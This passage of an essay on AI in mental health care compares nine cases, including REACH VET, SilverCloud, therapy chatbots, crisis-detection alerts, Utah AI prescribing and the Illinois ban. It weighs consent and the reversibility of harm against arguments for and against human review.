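Advance consent can reduce the conflict if it covers what happens after an alert. The man who made the balcony joke had agreed to let the app alert his psychiatrist, but not to a compulsory evaluation. Trusted Contact users know that their friend will receive only a short message. But nobody can foresee every crisis, and a clinician who believes a patient is about to die may have a duty to act despite what the patient agreed to.

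### The nine cases compared

| Case | Gained | Given up | Who decided | Is the harm reversible? | Did patients consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model | Errors that people could find and correct | Perhaps a little accuracy | Researchers | Not if a patient dies at home | Not applicable: a study of past records |
| REACH VET 2.0 | More cases found, according to its developers | A formula that outsiders could check | VHA | A needless call, yes; a missed suicide, no | Not to the scoring, but they can decline help |
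| Antidepressant experiment | No overall improvement | Accuracy when the advice was wrong | Researchers and prescribers | Usually, if a doctor changes the drug in time | Not applicable: invented patients |
| SilverCloud | Room for supporters' own judgement | Reasons and suggestions | The design team, after consulting supporters | Mostly, if staff notice a lack of progress | No, and supporters did not tell them |
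| Therapy chatbots | More flexible conversation | Approval of each reply in advance | Companies | Often, but not always in a crisis | They chose the chatbot, but not later changes to it |
| Crisis detection | A chance to reach someone in danger | Some privacy | Companies, and users who name a contact | A banner, yes; a police visit, only partly; a death, no | Adults opt in to alerts; linked teenagers get them by default |
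| Utah prescribing | Faster renewals | A doctor's review of every case | The state and companies | Depends on the drug | Yes, patients start the request |
| Public votes | Accuracy for jurors, explanations for Danes | The other of the two | Members of the public | Not applicable: imagined decisions | Not applicable |
| Illinois law | A person who must answer for therapy | Any benefit from therapy chatbots | Legislators | Not always, if someone goes without care | No individual choice |

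Whether the access argument justifies less review depends mainly on whether a mistake can be reversed. The argument supports less review for acne creams and mild anxiety, but not for a 90-day supply of nortriptyline. Garcia and colleagues' case for caution is likewise strongest where a mistake could be fatal.

Consent matters most to the argument for patient control. That argument supports Trusted Contact and counts against both SilverCloud's hidden predictions and the Illinois ban, which prevents a well-informed adult from choosing a therapy chatbot that a clinician provides. For the argument about reasons, consent and reversibility matter together, because a veteran who gets a needless call can hang up but a detained patient can't leave.

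The other columns matter more for the remaining arguments. The column on what was gained is the most useful for assessing the argument about psychiatric labels, because fewer suicide attempts are better evidence of a gain than closer agreement with psychiatrists. The column on what was given up matters most for the argument about relationships, which applies to therapy chatbots but hardly at all to renewing a prescription for blood pressure pills. The column on who decided matters for Holm's argument, because it shows whose values need to be disclosed.

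The arguments conflict most when a suicidal person refuses help. The person does not consent, and both detention and inaction can do permanent harm. Whether to act on an AI alert depends on how often such alerts are right and whether the help that follows reduces the risk of death.
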